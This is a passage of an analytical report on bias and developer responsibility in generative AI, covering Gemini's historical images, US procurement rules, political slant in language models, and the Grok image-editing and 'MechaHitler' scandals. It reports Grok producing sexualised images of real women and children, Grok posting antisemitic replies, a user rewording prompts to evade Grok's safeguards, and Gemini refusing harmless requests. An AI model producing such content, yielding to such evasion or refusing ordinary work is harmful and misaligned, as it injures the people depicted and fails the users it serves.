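It is clear whose output caused the problem when OpenAI trains on goblin references that its own models produced, but much less clear when a model learns from a web that contains years of output from dozens of companies, posted by millions of users. Each company can truthfully say that its contribution made almost no difference, and the latest developer can say that its model reflects the data it found.

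That defence is weaker than it was for the first models trained on the web. A developer whose own products helped fill the web with skewed pictures can't claim it had no part in the problem. A newcomer that contributed nothing still decides what to collect. It can compare recent text with text from before chatbots were common, add more human data, and test whether its model exaggerates patterns in the mixture. The general risk has been foreseeable since 2022, when Taori and Hashimoto published their limit.

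Shumailov and colleagues point out that the companies that trained models first have an advantage, because later developers will struggle to find text free of model output. They suggest that companies share the information needed to trace where content came from. It seems fair to ask this of the companies that produced most of the machine-written text, since only they can mark or record it at the source. Users who publish a picture or a tag without checking it also contribute to the problem, but none of them can see the total effect.

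The European Union's AI Act addresses the problem mainly by regulating the company that provides the finished system. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased output feeds back into the system's input.

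Neither duty depends on who caused the bias, so a provider can't avoid either one by blaming other companies' output. But both apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. A general-purpose chatbot or image generator doesn't become high-risk just because its output ends up in other companies' training data. Article 15's rule on feedback loops also excludes systems that stay fixed until their developer releases a new version, and most of the loops described here involve such systems. A separate article requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, which would help later developers filter it.

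Articles 10 and 15 were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them through a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

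## Gemini's historical images and the US order for neutral models

European law requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias and reduce it. Since 2025 the US government has been more concerned about developers who go too far in correcting bias, and its main example is a set of images Google's chatbot Gemini made in February 2024.

### Gemini's soldiers and Vikings

At the start of February 2024, Google added an image generator based on its Imagen 2 model to Gemini. Within three weeks, people were outraged by its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. It also seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people, as Gizmodo reported in *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

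The next day Google published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, an explanation by Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended, so it refused some harmless requests. In a staff note quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing and launch procedures.

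Photographs of German soldiers from the Second World War overwhelmingly show white men, so Gemini was almost certainly not reflecting its training data. It weakened a pattern that is nearly universal in both the data and history, and may have reversed it. Nobody outside Google can tell how much the pattern changed, because Google has published neither a count of the pictures nor Imagen 2's training data. Raghavan also doesn't explain what the tuning involved. Google may have trained the model further, or its software may have altered users' prompts before they reached the model.

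### Rewriting, retraining and filtering

Altering prompts and retraining a model can have very different effects on a historical scene. If the software adds an ethnicity to a fraction r of prompts, and the model follows the added words, then

share in output = (1 − r) × share without the change + r × share in the added words

Suppose that 25% of the firefighters a model draws, and 0.1% of its German soldiers of 1943, are not white. Software that adds an ethnicity to every prompt, and picks a non-white one three times in four, raises both figures to 75%, regardless of the training data. If further training instead multiplies the odds of a non-white person by nine, as a reward might, the firefighters again go from 25% to 75%, but the soldiers only go from 0.1% to 0.9%. Gemini's pictures look more like the result of words added to the prompt, or of training that taught the model a rule that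 also ignores context.

OpenAI had changed DALL-E 2 in a similar way in July 2022. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique meant to make pictures reflect the diversity of the world's population when a prompt mentions a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The announcement doesn't give the two rates, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It says only that the technique works "at the system level", whereas Biderman and colleagues describe it as adding words to prompts.

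The trigger for this technique shows how a fault like Gemini's can arise. The prompt "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't specify a race either, although almost any reader would infer one from the date and the army. A rule that depends only on which words are missing treats this prompt the same way as the firefighter prompt.

A developer can also change a model's output before training begins, by choosing what to leave out of the data. OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from DALL-E 2's training data, and tested the filter by training two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that for the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on unfiltered data generated more men than women, while the copy trained on filtered data generated men almost exclusively. Filtering out explicit pictures had amplified a stereotype about executives, compared with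 the unfiltered model. OpenAI suspected that the web shows women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that its filter may also have been biased.

The filter reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. Cuts of that size would turn an even split into 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94), or about 48% women, which is far too small a change to explain the results for "a ceo". The filter may have removed more women from pictures that resemble that prompt, or guidance may have magnified a small difference.

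OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. A classifier estimated the probability that each picture came from the unfiltered collection and the probability that it came from the filtered one, and OpenAI divided the first by the second to get the picture's weight. A picture with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 therefore had a weight of four. With these weights, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%. This correction was meant to match OpenAI's own unfiltered data, whereas the July change was meant to match the world's population.

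OpenAI loosened its broadest filters for DALL-E 3, and the *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this reduced the bias against generating women. The model still generated very few women in the Finnish comparison.

### The order and its guidance

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means models are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments"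 in the output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The order's definition of DEI includes the distortion of facts about race or sex, "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order's first example is a major AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The description fits Gemini, though the order doesn't name it.

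Google and the White House agree that the developer's intervention caused the pictures, but disagree about its purpose. Raghavan describes a reasonable aim that Google pursued without making a necessary exception. According to the order, the developer trained the model to put DEI ahead of accuracy. Google's quick withdrawal of the feature supports Raghavan's account, since the company evidently didn't want these results. But Google would have found the problem by trying a few historical prompts before the launch, so its lack of intent is only a partial excuse.

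The order's main example is Gemini's historical images, but its rules apply to models that generate "natural-language responses", which excludes image generators unless an agency decides to include them.

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December, relies on documents from vendors and contains no test of neutrality. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask about pretraining and post-training, system prompts, content filters, changes made to satisfy a foreign government, and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics.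 For picture and voice generators, agencies are to follow the guidance "where practicable". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that this lets vendors evaluate themselves and largely exempts existing contracts, which most of the leading developers have. Several organisations, including Hickok's own, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, warned OMB that the chatbot Grok violated the order, citing its talk of a "white genocide" in South Africa, but agencies kept using it.

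### Contract terms in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government, spent much of 2026 trying to turn the principles into a contract clause.

| Version | Effort required | Wording on neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | "Commercial efforts" | A neutral, nonpartisan tool that favours no dogma, with DEI as the example |
| June draft | Contractors must ensure compliance | The same without DEI, plus a ban on embedding ideological judgments through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts |
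| Final clause | "Reasonable efforts" | None, only accuracy, scientific inquiry, objectivity and the acknowledgement of uncertainty |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also barred a system from refusing a request because of its vendor's own policies. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, the June draft was stricter only on neutrality. The June draft was also the most specific about methods, as Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) shows. But every developer selects training data, and the draft didn't explain how to tell an ideological selection from an ordinary one.

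Contractors objected to being made responsible for other companies' models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes an industry coalition as writing that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which offers other developers' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does. The objection is fair for resellers, but it does not excuse the company that trained the model.

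GSA dropped most of the neutrality wording from the final clause, which took effect on 19 October, but the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, responded to the change with "Hallelujah" and called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means (both reactions in Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

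A contract clause cannot repeal the executive order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's purchasing office told its buyers on 20 October that compliance with both principles was mandatory and gave them template contract language. GSA's clause still has to go through formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

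### A picture of a chief executive

Neither the order nor OMB's guidance gives a proportion that a neutral model should produce. Suppose that women are 25% of the chief executives in all the training pictures, 20% of those in pictures whose captions leave the person's sex out, and 30% of chief executives in reality. When given the prompt "a picture of a chief executive", a model could be called neutral for matching any of these three invented figures.

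| Meaning of "neutral" | Women in 100 pictures |
|---|---|
| Matches all training pictures of chief executives | 25 |
| Matches training pictures with captions like the prompt | 20 |
| Matches the people who hold the job | 30 |
| Shows women and men equally | 50 |
| No correction by the developer, no guidance | 20 |
| No correction by the developer, guidance of w = 1 | 6 |

The last row uses the earlier formula for guidance. If half the people in pictures made without a prompt are women, guidance turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 1 to 16.

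Matching the world requires judgment, because someone has to choose the country, the year, the size of company and whom to count. OpenAI's 2022 target was the world's population, which would make about half of the pictured chief executives women, whatever their share of the actual jobs. Equal representation avoids these choices, but it gives absurd results for popes and for soldiers of 1943.

A developer who leaves the model alone still has to choose how to set the guidance, which is why that option has two answers in the table. OpenAI's filter raises the same difficulty. The reweighting that followed deliberately changed how often women appeared, so on a literal reading of the order it manipulated sexual representation. But it also undid a distortion that OpenAI had introduced, and a rule against all intervention would have forbidden that repair.

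The truth-seeking principle settles the historical cases, because a picture of a pope or a Founding Father can be wrong, and Gemini's were. It doesn't settle the case of the chief executive, because a picture of an unnamed executive isn't a factual claim, and a user who gets only one picture can't see a proportion in it. The neutrality principle would presumably count against a developer who aimed for 50% for the sake of diversity, but the order doesn't specify what figure would count as unmanipulated.

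Disclosure could avoid this problem. The order directs OMB to let vendors meet the neutrality requirement by being open about ideological judgments, for instance by disclosing the system prompt or the model's specifications. A developer could then defend choosing any row of the table, as long as users could find out which one it chose.

### Where political slant enters

For text, the dispute is mostly about political slant, which researchers have generally assumed models inherit from the web. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, cite Santurkar and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that models' answers to opinion surveys correlate with the demographic profile of people over-represented in web text. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, compared models with the positions of German parties and found that the models leaned left, especially the larger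 ones.

Post-training also seems to affect a model's political slant. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) draws on 88,110 answers from 11 models and reports that models trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left. It also warns that measures of slant are often unstable and that the popular Political Compass test exaggerates the slant of some models.

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to label samples of documents from the training data as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. The table shows the results for OLMo 3, excluding code and mathematics.

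| Training data | Documents with a political leaning | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| Late pretraining | 4.9% | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.6% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 2.3% | 4.5 |

The post-training data contains less political content, but that content is more one-sided. The real ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be even higher, because the labelling missed more of the left-leaning ones. For DPO, the contrast between preferred and rejected answers matters more than the overall ratio, as it did with gender.

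Ceron and colleagues then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 policy statements from European voting-advice tools. OLMo 3's base model already took the same side as the later versions on all eight policy issues. Across those issues, the correlation between the model's stance and that of its training data was between 0.91 and 0.96 at every stage.

This is good evidence that the direction of the slant comes from pretraining, but it can't show whether the model reflects its data or amplifies it. Correlation doesn't measure how strong the stances are, so a model whose stances were all twice as strong as those in its data would still score a perfect 1. The pretraining collections that Ceron and colleagues examined also correlate with one another at an average of 0.96, so a model would probably match a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well. Ceron and colleagues stress that they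 haven't shown that changing the data would change the model.

Bladon and Bent studied another kind of slant, a preference for one country over another, and reached a different conclusion. They gave seven pairs of base and chat models short accounts of conflicts between two countries, such as one in which a military plane strays into foreign airspace and is shot down. They asked each model which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. A real preference for one country requires different answers to the two questions, so they kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the preferred answer usually flipped.

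The clearest case was Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The base model's score for China was −0.15 in log-odds, too close to zero to count as a preference. The chat model's was +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour, and it was the only chat model that clearly favoured China. Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. Six of the seven shifts therefore matched the developer's origin, which could still be chance (p = 0.125), although a test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. The French model Mistral favoured France only when the questions were in French, and its results are less reliable because it often gave little probability to either permitted answer.

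These findings are compatible with those of Ceron and colleagues, because left-right policy and loyalty to a country are different, and post-training may create one slant while strengthening another. Base models also answer questions inconsistently, which pulls their scores towards zero. Bladon and Bent accept that their base models may have preferences that the test did not detect. But the results for Qwen, at least, show that a strong political preference can appear after pretraining, so a developer can't assume that a slant in its chatbot comes from the web.

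### Correction without consent

The order's complaint about hidden correction is serious. Someone who asked Gemini for a German soldier of 1943 got an image shaped by Google's preferences about variety, without being told about them or agreeing to them. A few companies can make such choices for everyone who uses their products. Even people who like the aim of a hidden correction have reason to object to the method, since another developer could use it for an aim they dislike. Alibaba's chatbot, for example, sides with China, which its customers presumably did not ask for.

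But nobody consented to the uncorrected output either. Stable Diffusion's pictures of mechanics include few women, partly because of how strangers write captions. In OpenAI's test, a filter for explicit pictures led to more images of men and fewer of women. Hickok argues that bias is inherent in the data and design of all AI systems. A developer who has measured an imbalance and leaves it alone is making as deliberate a choice as one who corrects it.

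Consent is therefore a better argument against hiding corrections than against making them. OMB's guidance is weak on this point because it lets agencies request the system prompt and an account of post-training but doesn't require them to. An agency that requested only the minimum could buy a model with a rule like Gemini's and never learn of it.

Publishing a model's instructions would not reveal slants that nobody intended, such as the rise in female characters during OLMo's post-training. The order's ban on "intentionally" encoding judgments doesn't cover them either. To reveal them, a developer would have to run the same neutral prompts on each version of a model and publish the proportions in the outputs, as outside researchers did for OLMo.

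The government can impose its own values too. A buyer may specify what it wants, but a test for "unsolicited ideological content" lets officials decide which content is ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that the final clause still gives an official some room to "force the hand of a vendor". If the vendor changed its model for all customers in response, people outside the government would get a correction they had not agreed to, this time based on an official's preferences.

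## Grok's image editing and the comparison with a pen

From late December 2025, users had Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, turn photographs of real people, mostly women and sometimes children, into sexualised pictures without their consent. This caused a worse scandal than Gemini's historical pictures, even though Grok was doing what users asked, while Google's software had added something they had not asked for. Musk blamed the users, and one of his supporters compared Grok to a pen.

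### The pictures and the pen

xAI owns the social network X, where users can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. Musk announced on Christmas Eve that Grok would now edit images and video, as Pfefferkorn recounts in *There’s One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*. Users soon asked it to undress strangers or put them in bikinis, and it often complied. One woman posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found an altered version in public the next day, according to court filings described in KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

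The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group. Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* reports that the group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those depicted children. The estimate for children corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so it could be off by a fifth in either direction by chance alone. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats an estimate as a minimum.

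Other counts used different definitions. The researcher Genevieve Oh classed 85% of the images that Grok's account posted in 24 hours as sexualised. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, reports that she counted about 6,700 such images an hour, against an average of 79 on the five other leading sites for them. DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability*, report that the French organisation AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in 53% of Grok's images, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

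On 3 January an X user called DogeDesigner defended Grok by comparing it to a pen. DogeDesigner argued that Grok's pictures depend largely on what people ask for, just as a writer decides what a pen writes. Musk also put the responsibility on users, replying that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X's safety team repeated the warning and announced no change to Grok, as Belanger (2026) reports in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*.

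On 14 January Musk added that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *I’m not aware of it*). He said Grok refuses illegal requests, and that when "adversarial hacking" of prompts gets round this, the company fixes the bug.

### Restrictions, investigations and lawsuits

xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers on about 9 January. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said this had turned "the creation of unlawful images into a premium service". On 14 January the company added technical limits, though some users reported that they could still get round them. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, France, Ireland, California and the European Union opened investigations.

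The EU's investigation was still open in early December 2026. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the week Vergnolle's article appeared.

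People depicted in the images also sued. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, filed a suit in New York on 15 January. Three teenagers from Tennessee filed a proposed class action in California in March, and new plaintiffs and a new defendant, Stability AI, were added in July, according to Michigan Public. Another suit, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, alleges that xAI reuses Grok's abusive output as training data. If true, xAI would have a feedback loop like the one that spread OpenAI's goblins, but with far more serious material.

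On 14 July xAI sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The complaint alleges that he opened accounts under false names and kept rewording his prompts after Grok's safeguards blocked them. xAI also stated that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for missing and exploited children, leading to at least 244 arrests. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) notes that xAI was itself being sued at the time by plaintiffs who argued that it was responsible for Grok's output, including the Labour MP Jess Asato, who sued in London, and the city of Baltimore.

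Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both states accuse the companies of misleading the public about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the product with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. X's safety team replied that it prohibits such images and that users had deliberately evaded its protections.

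The clearest rulings so far concern a Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August. It bars companies from letting users generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original photograph doesn't show, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to suspend the law on 4 September because xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, and that he left the constitutional question undecided. On 2 October an appeals court paused the law while it considers the case. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons, so neither ruling settles whether a state can hold developers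 responsible for such images.

xAI has a serious point about the law's breadth. It argues that the law could cover harmless pictures of shirtless men, and that 100,000 images could cost a company $50 billion, as TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* reports. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which is no friendlier to Musk than to the apps, also finds the law too broad. But Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that Grok was already behaving differently in Minnesota before the September ruling. A company that can change its product for one state has considerable control over what the product does.

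### The posts of July 2025

Six months before the image scandal, xAI had explained another of Grok's failures differently. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok then stopped giving public text answers and that, according to a statement on its account, xAI had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts.

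Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. Others blamed the internet. In the words of Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue*, they argued that Grok was "simply reflecting our increasingly hate-filled online culture back at us".

xAI published its own account on 12 July. A software update had restored old instructions for about 16 hours. One of them told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of the post it was answering and to "reflect that in your response". Others told it to be engaging and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to echo the posts in a thread, including extremist ones, when it should have declined. The company said that the fault lay outside the underlying language model.

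If this account is right, the training data alone cannot explain the antisemitic output. The model had learned from the same data before, during and after those 16 hours, and what changed was an instruction that xAI had written. The data still mattered, because a model that had never seen antisemitic text could hardly have produced it so fluently, but xAI could turn the mirroring off.

Whether Grok reflected or amplified what it read depends on the baseline here too. A reply that matches the tone of the thread above it reflects that thread, but a widely followed account that copies the tone of the most extreme threads probably amplifies them relative to X as a whole. xAI published no count that would show by how much, and outsiders cannot check which instruction caused the problem. xAI's explanation is still more credible than most corporate ones in one respect, because the company accepts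 that its own words were the cause.

### The best case for a neutral tool

The philosopher Joseph Pitt carefully defended the neutral-tool view in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014). Pitt argues that technological artefacts don't have or contain values, because people hold values and act on them, and objects do neither. If a value were built into an object, he argues, someone should be able to say where it is, but a blueprint shows only parts and measurements. An object's designers, owners and users also all have their own aims, so there is no good way to decide whose values it would contain. Pitt thinks that looking for values in objects distracts from the people who make decisions.

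*Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, supports the same conclusion. It argues that a free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks the causal chain between an earlier person's conduct and a harm. Someone who sells a kitchen knife contributes to a stabbing, but the attacker's choice comes between the sale and the harm. A user who picks a stranger's photograph and tells Grok to undress her makes this kind of choice. The user selects the victim, knows what the picture will show and could stop.

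This reasoning also protects general-purpose products. Image editors have a wide range of legitimate uses, and a developer held responsible for every misuse would restrict many of them. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, points out that people who knowingly prompt a system to make unlawful images can already be prosecuted, and that their victims can sue them for invasion of privacy or emotional distress. It says an operator may also be liable if it knowingly gives such people substantial help.

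On the mirror version of the argument, society is to blame instead. A model learns sexism from pictures and text that millions of people made, and users add more in their requests. On this view, the scandal revealed what men on X wanted to do to women, and a Grok that refused such requests would only hide it. The counts give this some support, since most of the people shown in minimal clothing appeared to be women. But nobody has compared Grok's pictures with its training data, and the requests alone may explain the imbalance.

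Pitt's thesis is stronger than the argument Musk's defenders base on it. Even if Grok contains no values, the people at xAI have some, and they decided how to train it, what to block and where to release it. Pitt advises looking for the people who decide, and they include developers as well as users. To clear xAI, its defenders would also have to show that its staff made no choice that mattered, which may be roughly true of a company that makes pens.

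### What the user did not specify

A pen leaves every mark to the writer. The table sets this beside an edited picture on X.

| Part of the result | With a pen | With Grok on X |
|---|---|---|
| The target and the aim | The writer | The user |
| The details of the picture | The writer | The model, from what it learned in training |
| Whether to carry out the request | The writer | xAI's instructions and filters |
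| Who sees the result | The writer | X, which posted it as a public reply |

A rough calculation shows how little a prompt specifies. Five words chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry at most 5 × log₂(50,000), or about 78 bits, while a 100-kilobyte picture file holds 800,000 bits. In an edit, the user's photograph supplies much of the difference, but it doesn't show what is under the person's clothes. The model has to invent the part of the image that causes the harm.

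Adding detail doesn't by itself make a manufacturer responsible. A camera records millions of details that the photographer never chose, and nobody blames its maker for a picture taken through a bedroom window. But those details come from the scene, and an ordinary camera can't tell one scene from another. xAI's software could often distinguish between images, and Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* that Grok already marked some as unsuitable for work and made users click to see them. The company could have used the same recognition to withhold them.

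The additions also differ in whether the user wanted them. Belanger mentions that in August 2025 Grok made nude images of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. The reporter at The Verge who obtained them had selected a preset labelled "spicy", but xAI decided what "spicy" would add. The comparison with a pen fails completely in such cases, because the user never made the choice they are supposedly responsible for. Musk's remark that Grok doesn't generate images spontaneously is true but irrelevant, because a request doesn't determine everything in the resulting image.

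For most of the January 2026 pictures, by contrast, users got what they wanted. The comparison is right about their guilt, but it omits that Grok, unlike a pen, could have refused. xAI relies on this ability in its own lawsuit, alleging in the complaint that Grok "refused to follow the prompts" until the defendant found wording that worked. If working safeguards count in xAI's favour, weak or missing ones have to count against it.

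The lawsuit also concerns an unusual user, a man in South Carolina. Somebody who uses false names and repeatedly rewords a blocked prompt bears more responsibility than the developer of a reasonable filter. But in early January a few plain words were often enough to produce an image, so a defence that applies to his case doesn't apply to most of the 3 million images.

Harwell and Tiku, in *Grok's Nazi tirade sparks debate*, suggest another comparison, likening Grok to an employee who would soon lose their job for writing the posts of July 2025. This comparison allows for discretion, which a pen lacks, and employers are generally responsible for what their staff do at work. But it risks treating Grok as a third party that can take the blame. A chatbot can't pay damages or feel shame, so any responsibility the comparison assigns to Grok has to pass to xAI.

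### Design, foresight and many hands

*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, is the classic reply to the idea that software is neutral until someone uses it. They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and distinguish biases by origin. A preexisting bias comes from society or the designers. A technical bias comes from the way a technical problem is solved, as with the search method in PULSE. An emergent bias appears only when people use a finished system in a setting it does not suit.

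One of their examples is airline booking software that listed its owners' flights ahead of better connections on rival airlines. Travel agents could scroll further, but they mostly booked from the first screen, so the order of the list determined where much of the business went. A design can shape the overall result even when each user chooses freely.

The same distinction applies to Grok. Users' intentions explain why a particular woman became a target, but not why Grok's account posted about 85 times as many such images an hour as the average leading site for them, since people with the same intentions could also use those sites. X's much larger audience accounts for some of the difference, but giving that audience an image editor was a design decision. The editor let a user alter a stranger's photograph and publish the result with one short reply.

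Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition fits only part of the scandal. A tool that undressed men and women equally often would not discriminate, but it would still be indefensible. They also ask designers to anticipate where a system will operate and who will use it, and xAI had ample warning. "Nudify" apps were already notorious, Grok's pictures of Swift had been in the news for months, and the company had marketed a "spicy" mode. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. When the edited pictures spread, Musk reposted some of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, so the person in charge knew what people were using the editor for.

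Salvaggio lists the ways xAI could have intervened: curating the training data, writing the standing instructions, altering prompts before they reached the model and checking pictures before publishing them. In Grok's public instructions, xAI wrote that "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is under age. Salvaggio suggests that this may have weakened other warnings about minors, which is plausible, though he reports no test of it. The charge of poor control does not depend on that line, because xAI restricted the editor within two weeks once governments objected and could have done so sooner.

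So many people contribute to a result like this that each can point to someone else. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Nissenbaum applied it to software and described other obstacles to accountability, including the habits of treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer. Musk's promise to fix "the bug" is an example of the first habit, because he described a foreseeable use of the product as an accidental fault in it.

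The people and companies involved in Grok's image edits include the user who typed the request, those who shared the picture, the engineers who trained the model, the managers who released it and the app stores that distributed it. The chain can extend as far back as the training data. The class action now also targets Stability AI, and the complaint cites a 2023 Stanford study that found child abuse images in the dataset behind Stable Diffusion. Grok is a simpler case than Stable Diffusion, for which different organisations collected the data, trained the model and ran the product. One corporate group built Grok's model, wrote its instructions, ran the network and published the pictures.

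X's risk reports left out Grok, although Vergnolle concludes from the corporate and technical links between them that Grok was part of X's service or a related system. If a platform can leave its own chatbot out of its reports, nobody has to assess the combination of the two, which was the source of the danger in this case.

Holding users more responsible need not make the developer less responsible, though the many-hands argument also assumes that it does. If a landlord ignores a broken lock and a burglar walks in, the burglar is fully guilty and the landlord is still answerable for the lock. Likewise, X can suspend, report and sue abusive users without reducing what xAI owes the people in the pictures.

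### "Neutral tools" under Section 230

A version of this dispute also arises in American law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects an online service from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The statute defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it, so a service can lose the protection for content it helped to develop.

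Nearly every service helps its users a little, so courts had to decide how much help makes a service lose its immunity. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), from the federal appeals court for the western states. A site for finding flatmates required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation, whether they had children and their preferences about others, and used the answers to decide which listings to show them. The court held that the site had helped to develop this content and had no immunity for it, but that it was immune for anything they wrote in an open box headed "Additional Comments".

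The court's test asks whether the service contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. Providing "neutral tools" that people might misuse isn't enough. A search engine that finds "white roommate" for someone who types those words remains protected, as does an editor who corrects a user's spelling. An editor who deletes the word "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a painting loses protection, because the deletion creates the libel.

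A company that loses immunity can still win its case. In 2012 the same appeals court decided that federal housing law does not cover people's choice of flatmates, so Roommates.com had not broken that law.

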